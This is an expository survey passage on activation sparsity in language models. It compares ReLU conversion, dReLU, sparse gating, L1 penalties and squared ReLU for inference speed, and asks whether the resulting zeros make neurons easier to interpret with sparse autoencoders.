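Korznikov and colleagues made neurons sparse so that people could interpret them. Many more researchers want sparse neurons because a language model runs faster if it can skip the ones that are zero. They have trained or converted models with up to 47 billion parameters, over a thousand times the size of the TinyStories models. If this sparsity also made features clearer, researchers could train SAEs on these existing models to take advantage of it.

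### How a zero saves work

In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ reads the input twice, through gate weights $w^g_i$ and a second set of weights $w^u_i$, and then adds a multiple of its output vector $v_i$ to the residual stream:

$$y=\sum_i \sigma(w^g_i\cdot x)\,(w^u_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

If the gate is exactly zero, the neuron adds nothing, whatever its other weights are. The processor can then skip the second reading and the output vector, and it doesn't have to fetch the weights for either from memory. When a model writes one token at a time, fetching weights often takes longer than the arithmetic. The processor can't skip a neuron whose gate is 0.001 without slightly changing the output.

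The processor still has to compute every gate to find out which ones are zero. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, work out the resulting limit. If a share $s$ of the gates is zero, the MLP needs all of one weight matrix and a share $1-s$ of two others of the same size, so its arithmetic falls by a factor of

$$\frac{3}{3-2s}.$$

The speedup for a gated MLP is 2.5 times at 90 per cent zeros and can never exceed 3, because one of its three matrices must still be computed in full. A simple MLP has only two matrices, so its limit is 2. These figures exclude attention, which takes as long as before.

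The savings shrink when the model processes several tokens together, because the processor needs the weights of every neuron active on any of them. If each token activated a random 10 per cent of the neurons, 8 tokens would together activate 57 per cent, and 32 tokens would activate 97 per cent.

### From one ReLU to two

By 2023 most new language models used smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, as these seemed to train slightly better. *ReLU Strikes Back*, by researchers at Apple, argued for returning to ReLU. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens with several activation functions of the form $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid. Setting $\beta=1$ gives SiLU, about 1.7 closely matches GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Accuracy was very similar across these functions, while the share of zero activations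 rose with $\beta$.

They also converted finished models by swapping the activation function for ReLU and training a little longer, which they called relufication. After 30 billion more tokens, the share of zeros in Falcon 7B rose from 1 to 94 per cent, and its average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8 to 65.2 per cent. Llama 7B, which has gated MLPs, reached only 62 per cent zeros, and its accuracy fell from 68.4 to 67.1 per cent. In a second stage, they added a ReLU after each normalisation layer, so that about half of the numbers that attention and the MLPs read from the residual stream also became zero. The arithmetic per token fell to between a third and a half of the original, and accuracy was less than one point lower than after the first stage.

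The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during this extra training, so one could predict the final sparsity before training began. The Apple researchers suggest that the network's behaviour may not have changed while its activations became sparse. If so, a converted neuron would respond strongly to the same mixture of contexts as before and would have lost only its weak, mostly negative outputs. An unchanged distribution doesn't prove this, since a neuron could start responding to different contexts and keep the same distribution. But it gives no sign that conversion separates features that had shared a neuron.

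Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, set out to explain why gated models stayed so dense. By their count, the usual conversion had raised sparsity in Llama-2-7B only from 40 to 67 per cent, and a shifted ReLU added another 4 points. (The 40 per cent must include values that are merely close to zero, because the original model's SiLU produces almost no exact zeros.) They noticed that the conversion had left the second reading of the input untouched, and that many of its values were negative. Their remedy, dReLU, applies a ReLU to both readings:

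$$h=\max(0,\,xW_{\text{gate}})\odot\max(0,\,xW_{\text{up}}).$$

A neuron is now active only when both readings are positive. If each reading were positive on half of all tokens, independently of the other, this condition alone would leave a quarter of the neurons active on an average token.

In a 300-million-parameter model trained from scratch, dReLU gave almost the same loss as SwiGLU, the standard gated MLP with SiLU (3.154 against 3.146). But when Song and colleagues kept only the largest 10 per cent of activations, perplexity on a Wikipedia test set rose from 28.5 to 29.2 with dReLU and to 112.4 with SwiGLU. Smooth gating had spread information the model needed over many small activations.

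They then converted Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B with 150 billion tokens of further training. About 90 per cent of the neurons in the converted Mistral-7B were inactive on a given token, and the two models generated text 2.83 times as fast on average. Mistral-7B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 63.7, but the activation function probably contributed little to this. Almost all of the gain came from grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 40.2 to 50.8 after fine-tuning on data that included mathematical word problems. The average on the other five benchmarks barely changed, from 66.1 to 66.2.

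One clear attraction of dReLU for interpretability is that a neuron's activation can no longer be negative, so two unrelated features can't share the neuron by taking opposite signs, as they did in the toy networks of Lecomte and colleagues. However, two features can still share a neuron if both activate it positively.

### Sparse from the start, or sparse later

Recent models reach about 90 per cent zeros or more by quite different routes. You and colleagues trained theirs, the Spark Transformer, with the data and procedure of Google's Gemma-2 2B. Each layer has 13,824 neurons, of which about 8 per cent are active. To avoid computing every gate in full, the gate reads only the first 1,024 of the residual stream's 2,304 coordinates. If $r$ is the number of coordinates the gate reads, $d$ the width of the stream, $N$ the number of neurons and $k$ the number that are active, the MLP needs

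$$2(N-k)\,r+4dk$$

operations per token, against $4dN$ for a dense MLP with the same number of parameters. With these values, the MLP does about 3.5 times less arithmetic. Each token also attends to at most 256 earlier ones, and the whole model needs 2.5 times less arithmetic than Gemma-2. Its benchmark scores are close to Gemma-2's.

You et al. also trained versions of Gemma-2 with plain ReLU, squared ReLU and top-k, for a sixth of the usual number of steps. ReLU and top-k raised the loss considerably, and squared ReLU didn't reduce computation enough. The top-k version had the same 8 per cent of active neurons as their own model and differed only in lacking the low-compute gate, so the gate improved quality as well as speed. This surprised them, and they don't explain it.

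Cetin and colleagues trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty from the first step. Their comparison of three 1.5-billion-parameter models separates the effect of ReLU from the effect of the penalty. Replacing SiLU with ReLU raised the loss from 2.240 to 2.255 and cut the number of active neurons per layer from 5,632 to 911. Adding the penalty raised the loss to 2.297 and cut the number of active neurons to 29. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 47.1 per cent with SiLU, 46.4 per cent with ReLU, and 46.2 per cent with ReLU and the penalty.

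They describe accuracy as essentially unaffected up to a coefficient of $3\times10^{-5}$, but in another of their comparisons it fell from 46.4 to 44.8 per cent at that strength. The recommended $2\times10^{-5}$ therefore looks close to the point where accuracy starts to drop. Larger models tolerated the penalty well, and at the same coefficient the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in a model with half a billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion.

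Lomeli and colleagues at Meta first trained with SiLU, then replaced it with R-S+, which equals SiLU for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Because the positive half stays the same, the model has less to relearn than with ReLU. They then continued training with an L1 penalty, raising its strength by 3 per cent at each step when sparsity was below a target and lowering it by 3 per cent when sparsity was above. In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, R-S+ alone gave 69 per cent zero activations at a loss of 2.153. Adding the penalty raised this to 89 per cent at a loss of 2.160. A model that kept SiLU and trained for equally long reached a loss of 2.145.

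Their second idea, like You and colleagues', is a gate that needs less computation. They build the gate matrix from a low-rank part and a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row, which raises the maximum saving above a factor of 3. A 5.8-billion-parameter model with such gates had 89 per cent zeros and a loss only 0.65 per cent above that of its dense counterpart.

| Model | Zeros among MLP neurons | Quality | Measured speed-up |
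|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, converted Mistral-7B | 90% | Level on five of six benchmarks taken together | 2.83 times, averaged with Mixtral |
| You and colleagues, 2B | 92% | Close to Gemma-2 on benchmarks | Up to 1.79 times on a CPU, 1.40 on a GPU |
| Cetin and colleagues, 1.5B | 99.5% | Loss 2.297, against 2.240 with SiLU | 1.18 times on a GPU |
| Lomeli and colleagues, ordinary gates | 89% | Loss 2.160, against 2.145 with SiLU (0.81B model) | 1.53 times on a CPU; 2.06 on a GPU, MLP only (5.8B model) |

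The sparsest model in the table gains the least speed, mainly because Cetin and colleagues tested it on whole batches of text, for which dense multiplication on a GPU is already extremely fast. By contrast, You and colleagues used an easier test, generating one token at a time. Speed is therefore a poor measure of how sparse a model is, and an even worse measure of what its neurons represent.

### Why L1 worked in one recipe and not in the other

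Lomeli and colleagues also tried their L1 penalty during pretraining, before conversion, and concluded that it was not worthwhile. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the penalty was applied while the model still used SiLU. After conversion, both models in each pair had the same penalty. At the highest strength, the 70-million-parameter model ended with 73.6 per cent zeros with the early penalty and 80.9 per cent without it. In the 0.81-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.3 and 88.7 per cent, and the early penalty raised the loss from 2.166 to 2.173. At the lowest strengths, the early penalty made almost no difference.

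This seems to contradict Cetin and colleagues, whose penalty worked from the first step, but the two groups penalised different functions. With ReLU, a neuron that the penalty has pushed below zero stays at zero unless the language modelling loss brings it back. SiLU has no such resting place. Its output is zero at $z=0$, dips to about $-0.28$ at $z\approx-1.28$, and then creeps back towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative. The L1 penalty depends on the absolute value, so it pushes $z$ in the following directions:

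| Pre-activation $z$ | SiLU output | Direction of the penalty's push |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Positive | Down, towards 0 |
| Between $-1.28$ and 0 | Negative | Up, towards 0 |
| Below $-1.28$ | Negative | Further down |

A penalty on SiLU therefore gathers many pre-activations around zero from both sides. When conversion to ReLU then sets all negative inputs to zero, neurons with inputs just above zero stay active. Without the early penalty, some of those inputs might have been well below zero. This calculation fits the result, but Lomeli and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found that an L1 penalty on a model that keeps SiLU produces little sparsity and harms performance.

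The two approaches also differ in timing. When Cetin and colleagues introduced their penalty late, the model ended up much less sparse, perhaps because a network can arrange its computation around a few neurons early in training but later depends on many. Lomeli and colleagues deliberately convert to ReLU late, because using it from the start can leave neurons permanently dead and because late conversion also works on models that other people have trained.

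The strength of the two penalties is hard to compare. By the printed formulas, the strongest penalty in the pretraining comparison was about 30,000 times as strong as the one Cetin and colleagues recommend, yet it left many more neurons active. A gap that large suggests one of the formulas doesn't match the code, perhaps because the code sums over neurons where the formula averages over them.

The result from Meta is evidence against training SiLU with a penalty and then converting the model, but not against using ReLU with L1 from the start. Neither experiment examined dictionaries. The difference matters for anyone planning to train SAEs on such models, because a model that has been sparse from the first thousand steps could have learned different features from a converted model, which learned its features before conversion introduced zero activations.

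### Squared ReLU

Some developers get sparse activations without aiming for them. NVIDIA's Nemotron models use squared ReLU, which computes $\max(0,z)^2$. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured 92.7 per cent zeros in the MLPs of Nemotron-H 8B, with no sparsity penalty. The figure varied very little across 256 batches of text, with a lowest average of 91.8 per cent. In a 162-million-parameter transformer that they trained, the share of zeros began at about 50 per cent and quickly rose to 82 per cent.

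They use the zeros to save memory during training. Their format stores one bit per neuron to mark whether it is active, plus the values of the active ones. At 92.7 per cent zeros, this takes about 2.2 bits per neuron instead of 16. The multiplications stay dense because a training batch contains many tokens that activate different neurons.

In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in models of six sizes, matched for parameters and arithmetic, and squared ReLU had the higher loss at every size. On the training data, the gap was 0.42 per cent in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 0.99 per cent in the largest (30 billion). They estimate that a 1 per cent reduction in loss is equivalent to saving 20 to 25 per cent of pretraining, and so recommend SwiGLU even though it ran up to 5 per cent slower. Their estimate leaves out any saving at inference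 from skipping zeros. They also tested only one unusual family of models, which keep their weight and activation vectors at length 1 and combine mixtures of experts with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. The size of the gap may differ in an ordinary transformer.

Other groups found gaps of a similar size. Cetin and colleagues found that loss was 0.7 per cent higher with ReLU than with SiLU, before any penalty, and Lomeli and colleagues found that converting to ReLU or R-S+ raised loss by 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. Exact zeros seem to raise loss by somewhat under 1 per cent in most of these models, which is small enough to make loss-matched comparisons practical.

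The number of zeros depends on more than the activation function. When Lomeli and colleagues converted a SiLU model to squared ReLU, only 40 per cent of its gates were zero, compared with 76 per cent for plain ReLU. Squared ReLU is almost flat near zero, so a slightly positive neuron adds almost nothing and training does little to push it lower. Zhu and colleagues found many zeros in a model trained with squared ReLU from the start, so something else must push pre-activations down in that case.

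Squaring could also affect how interpretable neurons are. If a neuron's pre-activation is 3 in one context and 1 in another, its outputs are in the ratio 3 to 1 with ReLU and 9 to 1 with squared ReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski observed that a neuron's weaker activations tend to be the mixed ones, so squaring should make the strongest and most coherent contexts account for more of what a neuron does. This is an inference from the shape of the function, and it resembles the early hopes for SoLU, which made a neuron's strongest activations look clean without making the whole neuron monosemantic.

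### Do the zeros follow meaning?

Activations can be zero even when a model is trained without a sparsity penalty. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on earlier evidence that these zeros result from the training process and not from properties of the data. They trace the zeros to the tendency of stochastic gradient descent to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. This suggests that a neuron may be silent for reasons other than the absence of the concept it stands for, so sparsity may not be a sign of interpretability.

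The link is easy to see in a simple ReLU layer. Let $w_i$ be the input weights of neuron $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to its activation. On one token,

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}\right\rVert^2=\begin{cases} g_i^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2 & \text{if the neuron is active,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

The weights of a silent neuron can change slightly without affecting the loss, so a layer with more silent neurons is flatter. The share of active neurons equals a measure of flatness divided by the product of the squared size of the inputs and the squared gradients. Peng and colleagues show that an equality of this kind holds in deep networks. In their measurements, the denominator grew faster than the numerator during training, so the share of active neurons fell.

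This argument gives no reason to expect one meaning per neuron, because a layer becomes flatter when any neuron outputs zero, including one that would have responded to two unrelated things. The neurons that stay active still have to carry whatever the model needs for its prediction, so their activity can't be arbitrary.

Earlier evidence in small models is consistent with this. The polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described was in a ReLU layer. In the chess models of Yang and colleagues, neurons scored slightly lower with ReLU than with GELU, and in the TinyStories models of Korznikov and colleagues, most of the gain in interpretability came from TopK. ReLU alone therefore seems to do little to make neurons interpretable, while a strict limit on how many are active can help a lot. But of these studies, only the chess one compares ReLU with a smooth function, and it scored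 neurons, so SAE latents could respond differently.

### What each goal rewards

Efficiency researchers need zeros that a processor can find early. If a neuron's gate is zero, the processor can skip the neuron's up-projection and down-projection weights. With dReLU, the gate can be positive while the up projection is zero after its ReLU, and by the time the processor finds that zero, it has already done two thirds of the neuron's work. This difference doesn't matter to someone interpreting the neuron, because its activation is zero in both cases.

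Some models save arithmetic by restricting what their gates can read from the residual stream. In the Spark Transformer, whether a neuron fires depends on only 1,024 coordinates of the residual stream. The other 1,280 can affect how strongly it fires, and in which direction, but can't switch it on. In Lomeli and colleagues' version for their 5.8-billion-parameter model, all the gates in a layer share 480 learned directions, and each adds one fixed coordinate of its own. For a feature to select neurons, earlier layers have to write it where the gates can read it. That might make such features easier to find, or it might force several to share a direction.

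Inference is also more efficient when the processor can reuse weights it has already loaded. *ReLU Strikes Back* reports that ReLU models often allow this, because they activate many of the same neurons for one token as for the tokens just before it. A neuron for a broad topic such as chemistry would stay active through a passage about chemistry, which suits both efficiency and interpretability. A neuron that responds to one particular word would also be useful for interpretability, but it would be inefficient to run because the processor would have to load its weights for a single token.

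Sparsity patterns chosen to suit hardware can also affect which neurons stay active. Zhu and colleagues mention a method for squared ReLU that keeps at most two nonzero activations in every group of four, a pattern that some GPUs can process quickly. Whether a neuron stays active then depends on the others in its group. If three neurons in one group each represented a feature of the current token, the model would lose one of them, even if no neuron in the neighbouring group represented a feature.

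The two goals differ most clearly over polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fires on 1 per cent of tokens takes the same compute whether those tokens share one meaning or have two. Merging two rarely active neurons into one saves memory and usually doesn't slow inference, so an engineer has no reason to object. Dead neurons are also harmless for an engineer, who can delete them, but they leave the layer with fewer working neurons, which may then have to share more features.

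Some findings are useful for both cheaper inference and interpretability. Cetin and colleagues counted the active neurons on each token and found the fewest on fragments of web links such as "doi" and "gov" and on contractions such as "couldn", where the next token is easy to guess. They found the most on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and at the very start of a text, where the model has no context yet. Across layers, activity was lowest in the first two and peaked before the middle. These counts can help an interpreter see where a model does the most computation, but not what it computes. They also suggest that a fixed L0 would be a poor fit for an SAE on such a model, since the number of active features may vary just as much.

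### Are ordinary models sparse enough already?

Interpretability may not require exact zeros. Arora and colleagues (2026) report that circuits in ordinary language models are already sparse in the neuron basis, meaning that a small share of the neurons accounts for a given behaviour. This can be true even if every neuron is active, because a neuron with a large activation may not affect a particular prediction. Its output vector may raise the scores only of words that remain unlikely, or a later layer may not use its output.

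This weakens one argument for sparse training. If an analyst can already explain a dense model's prediction with a small set of neurons, sparsity has less room to help, and any comparison must use the size of the dense model's circuits as its baseline. Gao and colleagues made such a comparison for sparse weights and still found circuits about 16 times smaller, so circuits in ordinary models can be much larger than they need to be.

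But a small circuit can still be hard to read, because its neurons may play different roles in other circuits. Suppose each of 1,000 behaviours depends on 100 neurons in a layer of 8,192. An average neuron then belongs to about 12 circuits. It may do the same thing in all of them, or it may respond to Korean text in one and to citations in another. An analyst who studies one behaviour at a time would see a coherent role in either case, because the prompts never bring out the other roles. Sparse circuits show that few neurons matter at once. Whether each neuron has one meaning has to be tested separately, and on that test Korznikov and colleagues' sparse neurons did much better than dense ones.

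Smooth models also tolerate some sparsity without retraining. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested this on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For each activation vector, they kept the fewest entries that made up a share $p$ of its L1 norm and set the rest to zero. With $p=0.8$, the vector $(5,3,1,1)$ becomes $(5,3,0,0)$. Their "critical sparsity", the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99 per cent of its accuracy, tended to rise with model size and varied considerably from task to task. Lomeli and colleagues report that this method reached at most 40 per cent sparsity in an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with the 89 or 90 per cent they reached after conversion.

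The smooth model in a comparison is therefore not fully dense in practice. Some of its small activations are noise that the model can do without, and an SAE may use latents to reconstruct them. If a ReLU model's SAE did better, that might be only because ReLU had already removed this noise. An experimenter could check by applying Szatkowski and colleagues' rule to the smooth model at its critical sparsity and training an SAE on the remaining activations.

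### A natural experiment

The efficiency researchers evaluated their models by loss, benchmark scores, memory and speed, but didn't train SAEs on them. Their work produced several pairs of sparse and dense models that someone else could train SAEs on. Some pairs are more closely matched than others.

| Sparse model | Dense counterpart | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues: ReLU at eight penalty strengths, including zero | Same model with SiLU | Loss; dead neurons |
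| Lomeli and colleagues: SiLU model converted to R-S+ | Same checkpoint, trained equally long with SiLU | Slightly higher loss; sparsity comes late |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg: squared ReLU | Same size with SwiGLU | Simple instead of gated MLP; loss |
| You and colleagues: Spark Transformer | Gemma-2 2B | Sparse attention; 13,824 neurons instead of 9,216; restricted gates |
| Song and colleagues: converted Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 150 billion more tokens; fine-tuning |
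| Zhu and colleagues: Nemotron-H 8B | Any SwiGLU model of similar size | Data, training length, Mamba layers |

Nemotron-H is the easiest model to obtain, but it is also the hardest to draw conclusions from. If its SAEs turned out better than those of a Llama model of the same size, the cause could just as easily be the training text or the Mamba layers as squared ReLU. Song and colleagues' conversion has the same problem to a lesser degree, because an SAE may reconstruct activations better or worse as a result of the model's additional training on 150 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics.

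The models from Cetin and colleagues are the most relevant to how activation sparsity penalties in pretraining affect SAE quality. They share their data, size and number of training steps, and the penalty acts throughout pretraining. From SiLU to ReLU to the strongest penalty, the average number of active neurons per layer falls from 5,632 to 911 and then in steps to less than one. This series could distinguish two patterns that a single pair of models could not. If sparsity helps an SAE gradually, its error at a fixed L0 should fall along the series. If contexts merge once active neurons become too scarce, as in the six-context example, the error should keep falling at the extreme end while the latents become harder to interpret.

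Loss also varies along the series, so part of any improvement could come from the sparser models having learned less. The models from Lomeli and colleagues allow a closer match. Their sparse 0.81-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 2.160, while a SiLU model from the same checkpoint reached 2.161 after training on seven ninths as many tokens in total. Conversion is also informative because it happens so late. If SAEs improved as much after conversion as they did in a model that was sparse from the start, the zeros themselves would be responsible. If they improved only in the model that was sparse from the start, the benefit would have to come from what a sparse model learns early on.

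In all these pairs, the choice of where to train the SAE could decide the result in advance. An SAE trained on the MLP neurons has an advantage with the sparse model because it can copy the few active neurons. The MLP's output and the residual stream allow a fairer comparison, since both are dense vectors in both models. Even there, many neurons in Cetin and colleagues' recommended model are dead, and a layer with fewer working neurons may have a simpler output for that reason alone. Comparing SAEs trained on that model with SAEs trained on Cetin and colleagues' version with revived neurons would show how much of any improvement comes from having fewer working neurons.
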